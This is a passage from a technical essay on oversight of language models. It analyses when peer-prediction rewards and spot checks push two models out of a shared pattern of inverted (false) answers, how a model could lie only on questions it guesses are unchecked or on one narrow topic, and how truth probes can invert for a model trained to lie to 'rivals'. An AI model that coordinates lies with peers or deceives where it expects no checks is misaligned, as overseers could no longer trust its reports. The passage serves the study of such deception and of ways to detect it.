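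Moving the models from one state to the other is harder. If one model becomes honest while the other still inverts, its accuracy rises by 0.6 but its agreement falls from 0.68 to 0.32. The change in its reward is

0.6e − 0.36(1 − e) = 0.96e − 0.36,

which is positive only if e is above 0.375.

| Weight on accuracy (e) | Both honest | Both invert | Honest model whose peer inverts |
|---|---|---|---|
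| 0 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.320 |
| 0.1 | 0.692 | 0.632 | 0.368 |
| 0.375 | 0.725 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.740 | 0.440 | 0.560 |

If an overseer uses a weight of 0.1, both models earn more when both tell the truth than when both lie, but each still loses reward by being the first to tell the truth. In the two-model training game, that weight would move the tipping point from 50% honest reports to about 41%. This would help models that start slightly below 50%, but not models that invert nearly all their reports.

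For two equally accurate models with independent errors on balanced questions, the threshold for e is 1 − 1/(2p), where p is their accuracy. It is 0.17 at 60% accuracy and approaches 0.5 as accuracy approaches 100%. More capable models are harder to move out of a shared lie because their lies agree more often. Copies that share all their errors are even harder to move. If two copies are right on the same 80% of questions, they agree on everything, so the first to become honest would lose all its agreement with the other, and e would have to exceed 0.625.

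Rewarding plain agreement also rewards constant answers. Two models that always answer yes get a higher reward than two honest models unless e is above about 0.52. Dasgupta and Ghosh's reward removes this problem by subtracting agreement across different questions. Two honest models then get the highest reward at any positive e, but the threshold for a lone honest model is still 0.375.

Mutual information has no such threshold if the overseer calculates it from the actual joint table. An honest model whose peer inverts earns 0.096 bits, the same as it would by inverting too. Switching to honesty doesn't change this reward and raises accuracy by 0.6, so any positive e is enough.

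However, this applies only to a model that switches completely, and training usually changes behaviour gradually. A model that inverts 90% of its answers is harder to predict than one that inverts them all. If an inverting model becomes honest on a random tenth of questions, it loses 0.035 bits and gains 0.06 in accuracy. With the reward in these units, that first step increases the reward only if e is above about 0.37. With a fixed reader like the one in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, even a complete switch loses 0.39 bits for the disagreement, which puts the threshold at about 0.40.

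Unlike choosing how to read finished reports, rewards don't require a separate label for every possible lie. If the overseer checks questions at random and the models can't tell which ones, each inverted answer lowers their expected accuracy reward. On 100 questions, honest reporting by both models then has a higher expected reward than any of the 2¹⁰⁰ shared patterns of inversion, even if the overseer checks only a few answers.

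The weight e can also differ from the share of questions checked. An overseer who checks one question in a hundred can multiply the accuracy reward on that question by a hundred. The reward stays the same on average but becomes much noisier, so training would need more examples.

### Spot checks with and without peers

When gold labels are available for some questions, peer prediction is a natural way to reward answers to the rest. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compares this with a simpler scheme. In both, a trusted evaluator checks each report with some probability, and a checked report earns a reward for matching the evaluator. The first scheme uses peer prediction to reward unchecked reports, while the simpler one gives them a constant reward.

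Their main example is students who grade one another's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but its length and spelling mistakes are easy to see. Students can base their grades on such features and agree almost perfectly. Gao and colleagues prove that when students have a second signal like this, no reward calculated from reports alone, without advance knowledge of how the signals are distributed, can guarantee that honest grading is the equilibrium with the highest reward. Such a reward can't distinguish the signal the teacher wants from the one that is easier to obtain.

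A small calculation shows what this does to the number of checks. Suppose a careful grader is right 80% of the time and the effort costs 0.03 points per essay. A superficial feature is free, is right half the time and looks the same to everyone. With constant pay for unchecked essays, effort is worthwhile if the probability of a check, p, satisfies

0.8p − 0.03 ≥ 0.5p,

so the teacher has to check 10% of essays. If unchecked essays earn a reward for agreement instead, careful graders agree 68% of the time and superficial ones always agree. Careful grading by everyone then pays better only if

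0.8p + 0.68(1 − p) − 0.03 ≥ 0.5p + (1 − p),

which requires checks on about 56% of essays.

Gao and colleagues generalize this to any peer-prediction method for which, with no checks and no cost of effort, the superficial equilibrium exists and pays everyone at least as much as honesty. This includes every method they knew of that works without advance knowledge of the signals and with as few as three reporters, such as plain agreement and Dasgupta and Ghosh's reward. Adding such a method never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the most profitable equilibrium for everyone. The constant payment also gives a stronger guarantee, because honesty is best whatever the other graders do.

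In the setting of *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020), peer prediction can therefore reduce the number of checks only if reporters have no low-effort shared signal that earns as much reward as the truth. Language models are unlikely to meet this condition, because they can all see the length, topic and wording of a question. The paper adds that students need not even agree on one superficial feature, since combining several could lead them to similar grades.

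Inversion fits the same pattern. If the reward for unchecked questions is constant, becoming honest raises a model's expected reward by 0.6p, where p is the probability of a check, so any positive p makes honesty the better choice. If unchecked questions are rewarded for agreement with a lying peer, the required probability is 37.5%, because an honest model agrees with that peer less often.

Peer comparisons can spread the effect of a few labels if graders are arranged in a tree, as in a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that Gao and colleagues describe. Trusted evaluators check only the graders at the top, and peer comparisons reward everyone below. The top graders have a reason to be honest, which gives the next layer a reason to be honest, and so on. In the running example, a model that earns its reward only from gold labels would be honest. A second model would then agree with it on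 68% of questions by being honest and 32% by inverting. The second model would need no labels of its own, provided that the first is also honest on questions that nobody checks.

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. It measures how strongly a reward responds when one person in a hard-working group makes slightly less effort, and expresses this as the share of tasks a spot-checker would have to check for the same effect. In one simulation with 50 workers and 500 tasks, rewarding plain agreement motivated effort better than checking 60% of tasks, and rewarding Shannon mutual information did slightly worse than checking 50%. The determinant reward performed poorly because its scores were very noisy.

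The two results concern different questions. Gao and colleagues required honesty to beat every other equilibrium. Xu and colleagues started from a group that was already working and assumed that everyone truthfully reports what they observe, which rules out relabelling. Peer prediction may be an efficient way to keep honest reporters attentive, but the simulations give no reason to expect it to make reporters who invert their answers honest.

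### Labels for the wrong questions

All these calculations assume that the checked questions are representative. Gao and colleagues also assume that each reporter uses the same strategy for everything it evaluates. A model that can guess which questions have gold labels can answer those honestly and invert its answers to the rest, and this could not be detected from the label count or the accuracy reward.

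Even with random checks, a narrow lie is hard to find. Suppose a model inverts its answers on one topic that makes up 5% of questions. Its overall accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. Distinguishing the two with a 5% risk of error each way takes about 2,000 random labels. An overseer who suspects the right topic needs only 11 labels from it to have a 98.8% chance of correctly judging whether the model is inverting its answers there.

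Random checks are often impossible because label-free rewards are most useful on questions that nobody can check. The overseer may have gold labels for school arithmetic but not for research mathematics. Easy-to-hard generalization is the hope that a method trained on labelled easy questions will also work on hard ones.

Canavan and colleagues tested this with a probe trained only on comparisons such as whether one number is larger than another. It separated safe computer commands from malicious ones with an AUROC of 0.87 in the 70-billion-weight Llama model. The unsupervised methods did much worse when nearly all their training examples were safe, but this probe wasn't trained on those examples. In the 8-billion-weight model, the probe reached only 0.67, while at least one unsupervised method reached 0.75 with balanced data.

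Even with the easy labels, this probe sorted public statements by political leaning. The labels established which direction meant "true" for numbers, but the same direction did not represent truth in political statements.

Canavan and colleagues also combined the approaches. They trained some probes jointly on the consistency loss for hard questions and gold labels for easy ones. In other tests, they found 128 or 256 directions without labels and gave more weight to those that worked on the easy questions. Some combinations were more robust to particular distractions, but none worked reliably across the tests.

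EleutherAI tested probes on models that made errors when "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The gold labels came only from easy questions in prompts that mentioned "Alice", which the models answered correctly. The probes had to rank harder statements in prompts that mentioned "Bob". A probe that used only the gold labels had an AUROC of 0.63, averaged over all layers. That is better than chance, so the direction was usually right, but it is far too weak to restore a guarantee.

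### Probes that invert in another context

A probe can also retain almost perfect information when it transfers but have the wrong sign. Jayabahu (2026) showed this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit. The model should report the bit truthfully if the user claims to be an ally and report the opposite if the user claims to be a rival.

Jayabahu used rewards to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model until it lied to rivals in every test. A truth probe trained on about 350 conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. The probe is meant to score a conversation higher when the secret bit is 1, but with rivals it almost always gave the higher score when the bit was 0. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

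In conversations with allies, the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give. A probe trained on these conversations could be detecting either one, and the overseer couldn't determine which by collecting more labels from allies. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposites, so a probe that detects the prescribed answer gets the true bit wrong every time.

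The inverted probe's scores still contain nearly all the information about the secret bit. One or two gold labels from conversations with rivals would show that the scores need reversing there. But reversing them everywhere would make the probe wrong for allies, so the overseer has to learn separately for each context whether to reverse the scores.

Some probes did not invert. In two models that gave every rival the same answer regardless of the secret bit, the probes trained on allies still had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. Testing a probe on allies couldn't show whether it would invert on rivals. With one set of instructions, two probes for the same Llama model both classified every new ally conversation correctly, but on rivals one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

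This evidence is limited because the probe trained on both contexts had about twice as many examples and may only have been reading a copy of the secret bit from the prompt. In a harder version where models had to infer the bit, none deceived reliably. But the argument about labels doesn't depend on these details, since it applies whenever two explanations agree on every labelled example.

The direction can even change within one conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start and as non-factual a few turns later, or the reverse. This happened mainly to information the conversation was about, while the representation of general facts mostly stayed the same. An overseer who rechecked a probe late in the conversation using gold labels for general facts, which are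 the easiest to obtain, could find that it still worked and miss that it had inverted on the conversation's topic.
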